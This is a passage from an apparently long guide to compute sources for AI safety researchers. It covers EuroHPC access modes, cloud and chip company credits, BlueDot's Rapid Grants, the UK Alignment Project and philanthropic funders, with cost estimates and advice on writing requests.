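Playground and Fast Lane are quick because EuroHPC staff take applications in order of arrival instead of comparing them with one another. For Playground, they check only that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). The application is short, and the Factory that hosts the machine helps new users get started.

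EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* restrict all three industrial modes, including Playground, to applicants from the industrial sector. EuroHPC describes Playground as suitable for "SMEs, Startups and entry level users" (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises), but the "entry level users" must also come from companies, so a doctoral student applying from a university is not eligible.

Fast Lane is for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* limits each award to one machine and three months. Using all 50,000 GPU-hours in that time takes about 23 GPUs running day and night. At the market rate of $2.74 for an H100-hour, the award would be worth $137,000, though some EuroHPC machines have older chips.

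A company that needs more can apply to Large Scale, where an expert panel evaluates proposals after each cut-off. The Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ says awards last three, six or twelve months. The industrial modes are free for small AI companies and start-ups, while other businesses can pay for commercial access, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

### Does AI for Science require an EU grant?

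Academic researchers can apply to the AI for Science mode without holding a grant. In early December 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) was still open to all types of scientific users, "whether funded or not by national or European programmes". Public bodies can also apply. Only industrial users must be taking part in a research project funded by an EU programme such as Horizon Europe. Other companies have to use the industrial modes.

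Several supercomputing centres give a different impression. EuroCC Montenegro's *EuroHPC JU Call for Proposals* describes the mode as being for people in EU-funded or nationally funded projects. IT4Innovations also ties it to EU funding, and LUMI says it is mainly for publicly funded research. EuroHPC itself labelled the mode "for Collaborative Projects" in its March 2026 slides and gave the length of an award as 12 months instead of six.

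The call is more authoritative because it sets the terms for applicants. The rule doesn't seem to have changed, since LUMI's *call for proposals for AI for science and collaborative EU projects* used the same "whether funded or not" wording in 2025. The shorter descriptions probably merged the two halves of the mode's name and applied the condition for companies to everyone.

Funding may still affect an applicant's chances. Under the June 2025 policy, EU-funded research projects had priority and passed without further evaluation. Under the current call, experts review all proposals, so it is unclear whether that exemption still applies. EuroHPC makes awards in order of arrival, so an unfunded team would be wise to submit well before the cut-off.

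Reviewers judge proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. The call is for scientific research that uses AI models, with an emphasis on ethical AI, foundation models and generative AI. Most white-box safety research should fit, but the proposal needs a clear scientific question. A plan to test whether a particular kind of training causes deception would probably do better than a general promise to make models safer.

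### What this means for different safety teams

A safety start-up in the EU has the best terms. It can try its code on Playground, move to Fast Lane within days, and apply to Large Scale if the product needs more training. For instance, a company building a monitor for AI agents could fine-tune several versions on Fast Lane and compare them. The project has to be for innovation, so a start-up may have trouble justifying a purely academic study.

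A university laboratory should usually start with Development access. It opens every month, so even a team that just misses a cut-off should be able to start in about six weeks. The award is for developing code and algorithms, but the team can also use it to measure how many GPU-hours each experiment takes, which matters for larger requests. According to a guide from the University of Stuttgart, EuroHPC proposals usually run to about ten pages and need detailed figures on how the code performs across many processors. EPICURE, an EU project, helps applicants and award holders improve their code free of charge.

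AI for Science is then the natural choice for the main experiments, and few laboratories will need Regular access. AI for Science awards can be large. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, a team member's account of one, reports an award of 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina, a supercomputer in Luxembourg. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. Each GPU node on MeluXina has four A100s, so the award came to 240,000 GPU-hours over six months, enough to keep about 55 GPUs running throughout. The team member values it at about $300,000, or $1.25 per GPU-hour.

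Safety non-profits are less certain to be eligible. EuroHPC's general rules admit any European organisation that does open-science research, including private research institutions, and AI for Science accepts research institutes. So a non-profit whose staff run experiments has a good case, but one that mainly trains people or advises governments has a weak one. Neither rule mentions charities by name, so it makes sense to ask before applying.

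Non-profits are unlikely to get access through the fast modes. EU law generally treats any organization engaged in economic activity as an enterprise, whatever its legal form, so a non-profit that sells evaluations might count as a small company, but one funded by donations probably wouldn't.

Independent researchers are probably ineligible. For an earlier version of the AI mode, EuroHPC JU (2024) required the principal investigator's employment contract to run at least three months past the end of the award. If that rule still applies, the leader of a six-month project needs at least nine months left on their contract at the start. People on short fellowships should check the current rule before writing an application.

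Users must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, contribute to events about the results and submit a final report. Open science also means making the results openly available, which raises the same problem for work on jailbreaks as in the American programme. The centres that run the machines can set their own limits on who may use them, according to CINECA's *EuroHPC Projects*, so a team should check the rules for its chosen machine as well as the call.

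### Applicants outside the EU

British researchers who need more than Gateway provides may be able to apply to EuroHPC while they wait for a larger British call. EuroHPC's list of countries eligible for machines acquired before 2020 includes the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Israel and Ukraine, but not Canada. For newer machines, the applicant's country must be in the EU or associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme. Individual calls can have stricter eligibility rules.

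### Safety-related projects that received time

EuroHPC has funded at least one project that is clearly interpretability research. In EuroHPC JU's *Explainable Internal Representations*, a team led by Georgios Paraskevopoulos at the Athena Research Center in Greece set out to repeat Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing a model's internal reasoning and extend it to models that handle images. The team planned to look for parts of the network that specialise in language, vision or sound, as areas of the brain do. The project received 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo, or about 200,000 GPU-hours, which is roughly 17 times the upper estimate given earlier for a typical published project.

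EuroHPC JU's *SAFER-CoT* describes another project, which trains robot-control models to anticipate and explain unsafe actions. Its researchers generate demonstrations of safe and deliberately unsafe behaviour, then use another model to explain the dangers in each video. The award ran for six months from February 2026, the same length as an AI for Science allocation.

Other awards are further from the usual concerns of AI safety researchers. EuroHPC JU's *Scaling LLM Alignment for Low Resource Languages* is about teaching models to follow instructions and preferences in languages with little training data. *Scaling Laws for Energy-Based Language Models* proposes a new type of language model that produces confidence scores as it works, partly to help businesses comply with the EU's AI Act. EuroHPC JU says the SafeLMM models were trained on data with toxic material removed.

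A company, Multiverse Computing, received the largest of these awards. It got 100,000 node-hours for a tool to find and remove data that makes a model biased or prone to false statements, according to EuroHPC JU's *Hallucination and Bias mitigation tool for LLM AI models*.

| Project | Machine | Node-hours | Approximate GPU-hours | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of models that handle images | Leonardo | 50,000 | 200,000 | June 2025 to May 2026 |
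| Safety-aware robot models | LUMI | 23,000 | 92,000 | February to August 2026 |
| Alignment in low-resource languages | MareNostrum 5 | 32,000 | 128,000 | January 2025 to January 2026 |
| Language model with built-in explanations | Leonardo | 50,000 | 200,000 | 12 months from February 2026 |
| Tool against bias and false statements | Leonardo | 100,000 | 400,000 | 12 months from August 2025 |

The GPU-hour figures are based on four GPUs per node and are not adjusted for differences between chips. All five awards are still far bigger than a full Gateway award in Britain, but small compared with what the EU gives its own model-building projects. OpenEuroLLM (2025), an EU-backed project to build open language models, announced that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours across four machines.

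These examples show that EuroHPC's reviewers accept interpretability and some kinds of safety work, but they don't show how often reviewers reject it. Applicants can search EuroHPC JU's public list of 475 projects for work similar to their own. Entries typically give the machine and the number of node-hours, so applicants can use them to check the size of their request.

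## Credits from cloud and chip companies

Companies that sell cloud computing or make AI chips also support researchers, often in countries where the public schemes don't operate. Most awards are small, and most require a university post. The main exceptions are NVIDIA's grants, which were large but had closed by August 2026, and a Google programme that lends chips to people with no affiliation.

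| Scheme | Maximum award | Who may lead | When to apply | Review time | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Academic Grant Program | 30,000 H100-hours | Full-time faculty | Closed by August 2026 | Not stated | 6 months |
| Google Cloud research credits | $5,000 once, or $1,000 a year for PhD students | Faculty, postdocs, PhD students | Any time | 6 to 8 weeks | 1 year |
| AWS Cloud Credit for Research | $5,000 for students, no cap for others | Full-time faculty and research staff, graduate students | Any time | 90 to 120 days | 1 year |
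| Google TPU Research Cloud | Temporary use of Google's chips | Anyone | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated |

Microsoft and Lambda are missing from the table because their current terms are unclear. Microsoft invites researchers to ask for credits on Azure, its cloud service, but publishes no amount, eligibility rules or review time. American researchers may do better to request Azure credits through NAIRR. In December 2024, Lambda, which rents out GPUs, announced research grants of up to $5,000, so applicants should check that the offer still stands.

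### NVIDIA's grants

NVIDIA's programme was the best match for safety research. Its March 2026 *Call for Proposals* on inference and agents included a theme on safety, security and privacy, which covered alignment, jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). Recipients could get up to 30,000 H100-hours, worth about $82,000 at $2.74 an hour, and up to two DGX Sparks, small desktop computers for AI work. In the previous round, according to Technion's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program*, the alignment track offered only one DGX Spark, while the track for training models offered up to 32,000 A100-hours.

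The full 30,000 hours would have been hard to use because NVIDIA allowed at most eight GPUs at once and cancelled unused hours after six months. Eight GPUs running nonstop take 156 days to use 30,000 hours, so a team that started a month late would have lost some of them. The eight-GPU limit also ruled out full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model.

Only full-time faculty at universities that award research doctorates could apply. Postdocs and students needed a faculty member to submit for them, and staff at safety non-profits needed a university partner. Projects that used AI models also had to include NVIDIA's own, such as Nemotron, wherever possible. This is a modest burden for jailbreak studies, which benefit from testing several models anyway, but a bigger one for interpretability researchers whose tools work only on another model.

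As of 21 August 2026, NVIDIA was not accepting new applications, according to its *Academic Grant Program* page, which gave no date for reopening. Vanderbilt University listed a registration deadline of 1 October 2026, but NVIDIA's own notice is more reliable. If the programme returns in its old form, applicants can expect to wait about three months for a decision. In 2025, the autumn deadline was 30 September and NVIDIA expected to announce awards in December, according to SCAI's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program*.

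### Credits from Google Cloud and AWS

Google's credits involve less paperwork. Google's *Application guidelines* require applicants to open a billing account, then send a research proposal and a cost estimate from the company's pricing calculator. Faculty and postdocs can receive the award only once, but can become eligible again by referring two other qualified researchers. Master's students can't apply. Google's 2024 eligibility rules also admitted researchers at non-profit research institutions in certain countries, but not researchers at companies.

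Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* require recipients to activate the credit within 60 days of the start date on the application form. Someone who enters the day of submission and waits eight weeks for an answer has four days left to activate it. It is safer to enter a date about two months ahead.

AWS can give faculty and research staff much more, but it takes up to four months to decide and won't expedite requests. Its scheme also has a narrower purpose. According to the AWS FAQ, it supports finite projects that build a shared tool, test whether a research task works well in the cloud, or train other people to use it. A team that wants to host a public test of deception in AI agents would have a good case. AWS won't pay for a laboratory's general costs or for ongoing research, so a team halfway through an interpretability study would have a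 weak one.

Applicants to AWS need an email address from an accredited research institution, which may exclude many small safety non-profits. AWS accepts applications from every region except greater China. It sometimes awards less than the applicant requested, for instance to encourage them to use spot instances. These are spare machines that AWS rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice.

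### What $5,000 buys

Credits are tied to one company's prices, so $5,000 can buy very different amounts of computing. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) put the median advertised price of an H100 at about $3.39 an hour by November 2026. The big cloud companies charge two or three times as much. Spheron, a competing GPU rental company, put the AWS on-demand price at $6.88 on 12 October. *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (GPUPriceBook, 2026) listed the same AWS price in June and $10.98 for Google.

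| Price | Cost per H100-hour | H100-hours for $1,000 | H100-hours for $5,000 | Running time of eight H100s for $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | 365 | 1,825 | 9.5 days |
| Median advertised rate, November 2026 | $3.39 | 295 | 1,475 | 7.7 days |
| AWS, on demand | $6.88 | 145 | 727 | 3.8 days |
| Google Cloud, on demand | $10.98 | 91 | 455 | 2.4 days |

The large clouds sell H100s in machines of eight, according to GPUPriceBook, so a researcher who needs one GPU may have to pay for all eight. At Google's price, that costs $88 an hour, so a doctoral student's $1,000 would last about eleven hours. The money lasts longer on older or smaller GPUs, if the model fits on them.

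Even a small supercomputer allocation provides far more compute than a $5,000 Google credit. An Explore award from ACCESS provides about 6,250 A100-hours on Jetstream2, almost fourteen times the 455 H100-hours the credit buys. The H100 is faster, but even if each of its hours did the work of three A100-hours, the credit would provide less than a quarter of the allocation's compute. A full Gateway award in Britain provides 22 times as many GPU-hours as the credit.

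Google's prices account for most of the gap. At $2.74 an hour, $5,000 would buy 1,825 H100-hours, or roughly 5,500 A100-hours on the same assumption, which is close to the size of an Explore award. A researcher who can choose between $5,000 in cash and $5,000 in Google credits should take the cash, unless the project needs something only Google sells.

Google's credits take six to eight weeks, so they are also slower than both NAIRR's Start-Up track and Gateway. Credits make most sense for researchers in countries without a comparable public scheme, or for short experiments that can't wait in a supercomputer queue. Google has told applicants that its credits are seed funding "not designed to fully fund research".

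### Larger credits through a university

Some universities distribute larger awards than a company gives individuals. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) offers its researchers up to $100,000 in Google Cloud credits, funded by a gift from Google. Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants* requires one paragraph for requests up to $5,000, one page up to $20,000, and two pages above that. Students can apply if an eligible faculty member endorses the proposal. The 2026 call closed on 16 September, and HAI planned to update applicants by early November, about seven weeks later.

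Stanford HAI chooses which projects receive Google's cloud credits. Reviewers consider a project's likely impact, fit with the institute's interests, potential for collaboration between departments, and need for the cloud. They don't attempt a detailed technical evaluation. This approach could help a safety project with a clear social purpose, though the institute prefers work that makes distinctive use of Google's services. It also gives priority to small and medium requests, warns that competition is now strong, and may award only part of the amount requested.

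At $10.98 per H100-hour, the full $100,000 buys about 9,100 hours, slightly less than one Gateway award. The scheme is still convenient for people at Stanford, who compete only with colleagues. Florida State University ran a similar competition with AWS in early 2026, with awards of up to $20,000. Only full-time faculty could lead a project. Researchers elsewhere can ask their computing office whether it has a similar agreement with a cloud provider, since these calls often get little publicity outside the university.

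### Free chips from Google

The TPU Research Cloud lends researchers tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, for free. Anyone can express interest, according to Google's *FAQ*, so this is one of the few schemes open to independent researchers and undergraduates. Participants must share their results publicly and give Google detailed feedback. In a tutorial on the programme, Alpha Romer Coma describes getting 30 days of TPU time within three or four days of completing the forms.

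It is unclear whether Google still accepts new applicants. Google still invited sign-ups in its FAQ in July 2026, but one application form, *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*, had stopped accepting responses by the end of May. In late August, the text of Google's *TPU Research Cloud* page no longer included the "Apply now" link from an earlier version. Google may have moved the form, so researchers should look for a working one before they start learning to use TPUs.

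Participants still pay for data storage and an ordinary virtual machine to control the TPUs. Google calls these costs "generally minimal", which is fair for someone with a grant or salary, but every participant needs a way to pay them.

Google granted TPUs to Rafy, an undergraduate in Bangladesh who was studying the internals of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model. But Google's billing check required an international credit card, Rafy wrote in *Student researcher blocked*, a forum post from May 2026 or earlier. Rafy had applied for Google Cloud research credits to cover costs other than the TPUs, which sat idle during the wait. The application probably had no chance of success, because Google's guidelines limit those credits to PhD students, postdocs and faculty.

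In July 2026, the FAQ still excluded everything except the TPUs. Researchers who qualify for credits can also receive them too late. If TPU access lasts 30 days, as it did for Coma, it will end before Google finishes a six-week review of a credit application. Researchers can avoid this by getting the credits before they request the TPUs.

Permission to use TPUs doesn't guarantee that any are available. In the undated forum post *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, gzhu06 reported several days of "no capacity" errors when requesting a large group of older TPUs. A reply advised participants who need many chips to contact the programme's support team with their timeline and requirements. Access may also cover only certain regions, so a researcher can have permission in one region while the available chips are in another.

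### Moving code to TPUs

Most open-source safety code runs on NVIDIA GPUs through PyTorch, a widely used software library. To run it on TPUs, researchers have usually had to rewrite it in JAX, a Google library, or run PyTorch through a compiler called XLA. XLA works best on long, uninterrupted calculations with fixed-size inputs. Interpretability code often stops partway through a model to read or change its activations, so it can run slowly until someone reorganises it. Researchers also have to replace any routines written specifically for NVIDIA chips.

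Moving a project to TPUs can cost more than the hardware would have. If it takes an engineer earning $145,000 a year two weeks, that time costs about $5,600, which is more than Google's largest individual credit. The effort is easier to justify for a long series of training runs than for a single experiment. Moving may also be getting easier, because in autumn 2026 Google announced on its developer forum the open-source release of TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch directly on TPUs. A small experiment with TorchTPU is a sensible first step for anyone considering a move.

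### Storage, data transfer and expiry dates

Large cloud companies also charge about $0.08 per gigabyte to move data out, according to Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive*. Black-box researchers will pay little, because their results are mostly text. Downloading even a model with 70 billion weights costs about $11.

Downloading saved activations can be expensive. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer over 100 million tokens take up about 1.6 terabytes and cost $131 to download. Activations from all 80 layers would take up 131 terabytes and cost about $10,500, excluding storage, which is twice the value of a $5,000 credit. Researchers can avoid most of this cost by analysing activations on the rented machine and downloading only the results.

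Prices can change while an application is under review. Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* reports that Lambda raised its H100 price from $2.99 to at least $3.99 an hour in early 2026, so a $5,000 credit there bought a quarter less H100 time. AWS cut its H100 price by 44% in June 2025, which helped people who already held its credits.

A GPU shortage is more damaging when credits have an expiry date. AWS credits pay only for on-demand and spot machines, so holders can't use them to reserve GPUs in advance. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that during the shortage of early 2026, customers who had on-demand GPUs kept them even as prices rose. A researcher who leaves the main experiment until the last month of the award might find no machines available before the credits expire.

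## Cash grants that can be spent on compute: BlueDot and the Alignment Project

Cash lets researchers choose their own compute, but the grants vary widely in size and speed. BlueDot, the AI safety training organisation, gives up to $20,000 and takes about five days to decide. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, gave research teams between £50,000 and £1 million in its first round, plus computing credits. Only BlueDot was still taking applications in late 2026.

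### BlueDot's Rapid Grants

By late November 2026, BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 grants, a mean of about $3,200, according to its *Rapid Grants*. Applicants describe their plan and budget in a form that takes about 15 minutes. The work can concern AI safety or biosecurity, and the money can pay for compute, tools, travel, events or the researcher's own time and living costs. Many of the grants probably bought no compute, so the mean is only a rough guide to what a compute request might receive.

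The programme started with much smaller sums, mainly for compute. BlueDot first offered grants to people on its Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, a project-based course. It expected to give $50 to $100 for a first experiment and up to $500 once the participant had promising results, with a separate application for each stage. The money covered API costs, rented GPUs, paywalled papers and hosting, but not the participant's time. BlueDot suggested running smaller experiments on Google Colab's free GPU while waiting for a decision.

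This limited BlueDot's losses on ideas that failed. Even $100 is useful for a pilot. At autumn 2026 prices, the 2,000-prompt test on Claude Opus 5.5 described earlier costs $56, so $100 would pay for one such test and $500 would pay for eight.

BlueDot later offered £50 to £1,000 to participants and facilitators on all its courses, and began covering costs such as conference travel and recruiting people for experiments. It had made 77 grants totalling just over $50,000, or about $650 each, when it announced a new ceiling of $10,000. Most had paid for compute or API credits, typically a few hundred dollars for evaluations, training small models or repeating published safety research. But BlueDot thought some of its most valuable grants had paid for other things, so it also widened the range of costs it would cover.

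The ceiling has since doubled again. At the median advertised price of $3.39 an hour, $20,000 rents an H100 for about 5,900 hours, half the upper estimate given earlier for a typical published project. The mean grant buys about 940 hours, enough to run eight H100s for just under five days. Alternatively, it would pay for 640 of the $5 agent runs on Opus 5.5. That would cover a modest fine-tuning study or a good black-box evaluation, but not dozens of long training runs.

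BlueDot can't examine each proposal closely at this speed. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists one full-time grantmaker there but describes many of its figures as best guesses. Larger requests may get more attention. When the ceiling was $10,000, BlueDot said it might arrange a short call about any request above $5,000.

### Who can get a Rapid Grant, and how BlueDot pays

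BlueDot doesn't list a university post or a registered organisation among its requirements, so independent researchers can apply without a host. Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, but BlueDot says they are more likely to succeed if they are course participants, alumni, facilitators or active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community.

This preference is practical, because a five-day review leaves little time to check a stranger's record. It disadvantages capable people from neighbouring fields, such as a doctoral student in computer security who knows nobody in AI safety. BlueDot doesn't say how much difference membership makes, but the form takes only 15 minutes, so such a student loses little by applying.

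BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries, including India, China and Russia. It treats sanctions as a separate restriction, so the list presumably reflects other legal or banking problems too. The rule concerns where the money goes, so an Indian researcher working in Britain may still be eligible, but should ask before applying.

BlueDot used to reimburse people for approved spending, so they had to pay up front. It now pays a single lump sum after the grantee submits a claim and passes any checks. The acceptance email explains when to expect payment. The five days cover only the decision, so a researcher without savings should wait for confirmation of the payment date before renting GPUs. Transfer fees and currency exchange can reduce the amount that arrives.

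Grantees need written permission to make material changes to how they use the money. They must send a short report within 60 days of finishing the work or reaching the end of the grant period.

### The Alignment Project's first round

The British government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from a group of governments, companies and philanthropists. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the government's press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic was also a founding partner, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later.

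The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Institute shortlisted 101 and the funders chose 60. At most 7.5% of all applications succeeded, compared with about 59% of those shortlisted. Most rejections therefore came at the first stage, where the form allowed only 500 words for the research problem and another 500 for the deliverables and timetable.

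The government announced the grantees on 19 February 2026. They came from eight countries, according to its press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Neither announcement breaks down the applications by country, so it is hard to know whether the narrow spread reflects proposal quality, the number of proposals from each country or the reviewers' preferences.

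It is also unclear how much the 60 projects received. Both announcements describe £27 million as the total funding available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says the first round awarded more than £27 million. If the projects shared £27 million, they received an average of about £450,000 each. The Institute doesn't say whether the total includes the AWS credits.

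Some projects need far more computing than others. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are testing a new way of training models whose results should be easier to predict, and plan to try it at "meaningful scale". Another team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, which may need few GPUs or none. An equal split of the AWS credits, about £83,000 per project, would have made little sense for such different work.

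The planned timetable was fairly quick for awards of this size. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, first-stage applications closed on 10 September 2025, shortlisted teams submitted full proposals by 15 October, and decisions were due between 5 and 19 November. A team that applied on the last day could expect an answer in eight to ten weeks. The public announcement came three months later, but the Institute may have told successful applicants much earlier.

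### Requesting compute from the Alignment Project

Applicants didn't need a separate application for compute. They requested it as part of a package that could combine cash, computing credits and advice from researchers. The process had three steps:

1. In the first form, the applicant had up to 200 words to outline and justify the whole budget. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for a fuller budget only from shortlisted teams.
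2. A shortlisted team worked with one of the Institute's researchers to refine the proposal and match the budget to the experiments. This researcher had no vote on the final decision.
3. The funders considered the amount requested, the reasons for it, the length of the project and its technical needs, then assembled a package for each successful team.

The computing credits came from AWS and other providers. A team could also request dedicated hardware (machines that no other customer shares) if it needed this for safety or security, but the request had to be proportionate, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Dedicated hardware could be valuable for work on dangerous capabilities, where a leak of data or model weights might do harm.

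Teams could also include computing in the cash part of the budget, because the fund covered access to computing resources. It didn't cover equipment mainly for use after the project ended, so a laboratory would probably have had trouble justifying the purchase of a GPU server for a six-month study, but could have rented one.

The payment terms made credits more attractive than cash for some teams. The AI Security Institute normally paid monthly in arrears, after the team had reported on its progress, though it could make one advance payment in exceptional circumstances. Renting eight H100s for a month costs about $16,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, which the host organisation would normally have had to pay first. A university can usually do this, but a new non-profit may not have the cash. Credits avoid the problem but tie the team to the provider's prices.

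### Who could apply to the Alignment Project

The Institute invited applications from universities, companies, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world, but its detailed rules required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the full length of the grant. This excluded most doctoral students from leading a project, though they could join as collaborators and the grant could pay for their work.

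Independent researchers could apply alone. The Institute expected to pair successful ones, case by case, with an organisation to receive and manage the money, whereas the American and British supercomputer schemes leave applicants to find their own host. Reviewers still wanted evidence of earlier research, and the Institute warned people changing careers that approval was less likely without it.

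Companies faced different terms from universities and non-profits. Some could receive venture capital instead of a grant, with the investor taking a share of the company. Any organisation that counted as an enterprise under British subsidy law could be ineligible for a grant if it had received more than £315,000 of certain public subsidies in the previous three financial years.

The agreement was with the university and ended if the lead applicant moved to another university. Publication rules depended on which member of the coalition supplied the money, so a team planning to publish had to check them before signing.

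### Did a second round open?

The second round promised for summer 2026 in both February announcements had not opened by mid-August. In March, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date, but by 13 August the institute was telling researchers that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to offer other academic grants but gave no dates or terms, and it did not explain the change.

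The Institute also has a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. It may provide compute in some cases. The stages listed in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* add up to eight to ten weeks from first application to decision. The fund opened in March 2025, and at the end of May 2026 the Institute still described how to apply. But the same description lists a June 2025 webinar as upcoming, so researchers may want to confirm the fund is open before preparing a proposal.

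### Other funders of AI safety research

The Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences have all funded AI safety research. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, and two newer funds, the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons, have taken over most of its role. The table gives the latest terms for each.

| Funder | Size of grant | Stated decision time | Support for compute | Status in 2026 |
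|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Not stated | Cash | Open at all times |
| Lightcone Commons | Not stated | About two months in the first round | Cash | Rounds about every three months |
| Manifund | About $26,000 on average in 2025 | Days in some cases | Cash | Open in mid-2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | $200,000 or more for new organisations | "Rapid", with no figure | Cash | Open to founders |
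| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 to more than $5 million | Not stated | Cash, its own machines and API credits | Larger call closed in May |

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious place to request a small grant. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its managers decided to step back, partly to do other work. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing lead also explains that grants to individuals and companies often took disproportionate time and created legal risks for the fund's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. This may be partly why so few funders deal directly with independent researchers.

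EA Funds, the part of the charity that ran the fund, once aimed to decide on most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. By February 2025 the managers had moved to fixed rounds, according to *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025), so an applicant's wait also depended on how far off the next deadline was.

Its successor accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time. Grants above $300,000 are rare, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. At the launch, EA Funds said it wouldn't give a decision time until it could meet one, and warned that answers would be slow in the first few months. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for only six grants of $150,000, and was trying to raise more. Until it reports how long decisions take, relying on it is risky for an applicant with a conference deadline.

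Most of the old fund's remaining money is going to projects through Lightcone Commons, where applicants can reach several donors with one form. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost. Applicants don't need to be charities or based in the United States.

Lightcone Commons expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and recommendations were due on 23 October. The organisers have imported most of the Long-Term Future Fund's pending applications, with the applicants' consent, so anyone still waiting for an answer can check whether theirs was included.

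### Manifund and Coefficient Giving

Manifund is the closest alternative to BlueDot for a quick cash grant. It gave about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Some decisions are made by regrantors, people whom donors trust to award money on their own judgement. One interested regrantor can be enough, so a grant can come through in days, but an applicant who interests no one may get nothing. Manifund also makes everything public, which could be awkward for a proposal about jailbreaks or an unpublished idea.

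Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Very little of this money is available to researchers who only need GPUs for an experiment.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research, which closed that April, was much more suitable. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those invited to submit a full proposal would normally get a decision about two months later, though Open Philanthropy expected to make some decisions faster (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million, and researchers could request money just for model APIs or cloud computing.

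In mid-November 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* listed no open call for individual technical research projects. The closest option was Project Tailwind, for people starting organisations to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its smallest grants are $200,000 to $2 million, usually for nine to 18 months of planning or research. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving promises a rapid decision after a short pitch meeting, but warns that many applicants may never get a reply. It also automatically rejects proposals that its systems identify as AI-generated.

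Coefficient Giving can be very fast when it wants to support someone. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. But the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so this is a poor guide to how long an unknown researcher would wait.

Most researchers are more likely to benefit through an organisation that Coefficient Giving already funds. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging grantees to plan larger compute budgets, and recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control. A researcher who joins a funded group, or finds a collaborator there, may be able to use its GPUs without applying for a grant.

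### Schmidt Sciences and direct access to machines

Schmidt Sciences provides compute more directly than the other large philanthropic funders. In its 2026 pilot on interpretability, researchers could request either money for compute or access to the foundation's own computing resources. Successful teams would also get API credits and help from software engineers. The grants were $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website.

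Schmidt Sciences wanted methods for detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering them towards truthful answers, so a general study of how models store facts would have been harder to fund. But for a team working on deception, the GPUs, API credits and engineers made an unusually complete package.

*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a broader call, offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in the other. Individuals, teams and institutions anywhere could apply, but it closed on 17 May 2026. Neither listing gives a decision time. Foresight Institute, a smaller funder, also offers grants with access to machines, mainly for people who will work at its hubs.

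## How to write the request: concrete experiments and a justified amount

Applications for compute are usually short, so in a request for supercomputer time, the space is probably better spent on the planned experiments and the calculation behind the amount than on why AI risk matters. Applicants to safety charities and Britain's Gateway route do have to explain why their work matters, but the explanation needs to be about the project itself, so a general case for AI safety does little good there either.

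### What supercomputer reviewers judge

NAIRR's reviewers use six criteria for research proposals, which Dahan and colleagues set out in January 2026:

- fit with NAIRR's focus areas
- readiness to start, and potential for progress in the near term
- feasibility of the technical approach
- need for the computing or support that NAIRR offers
- the team's knowledge and experience of this kind of work
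- the estimated amount of computing and the justification for it.

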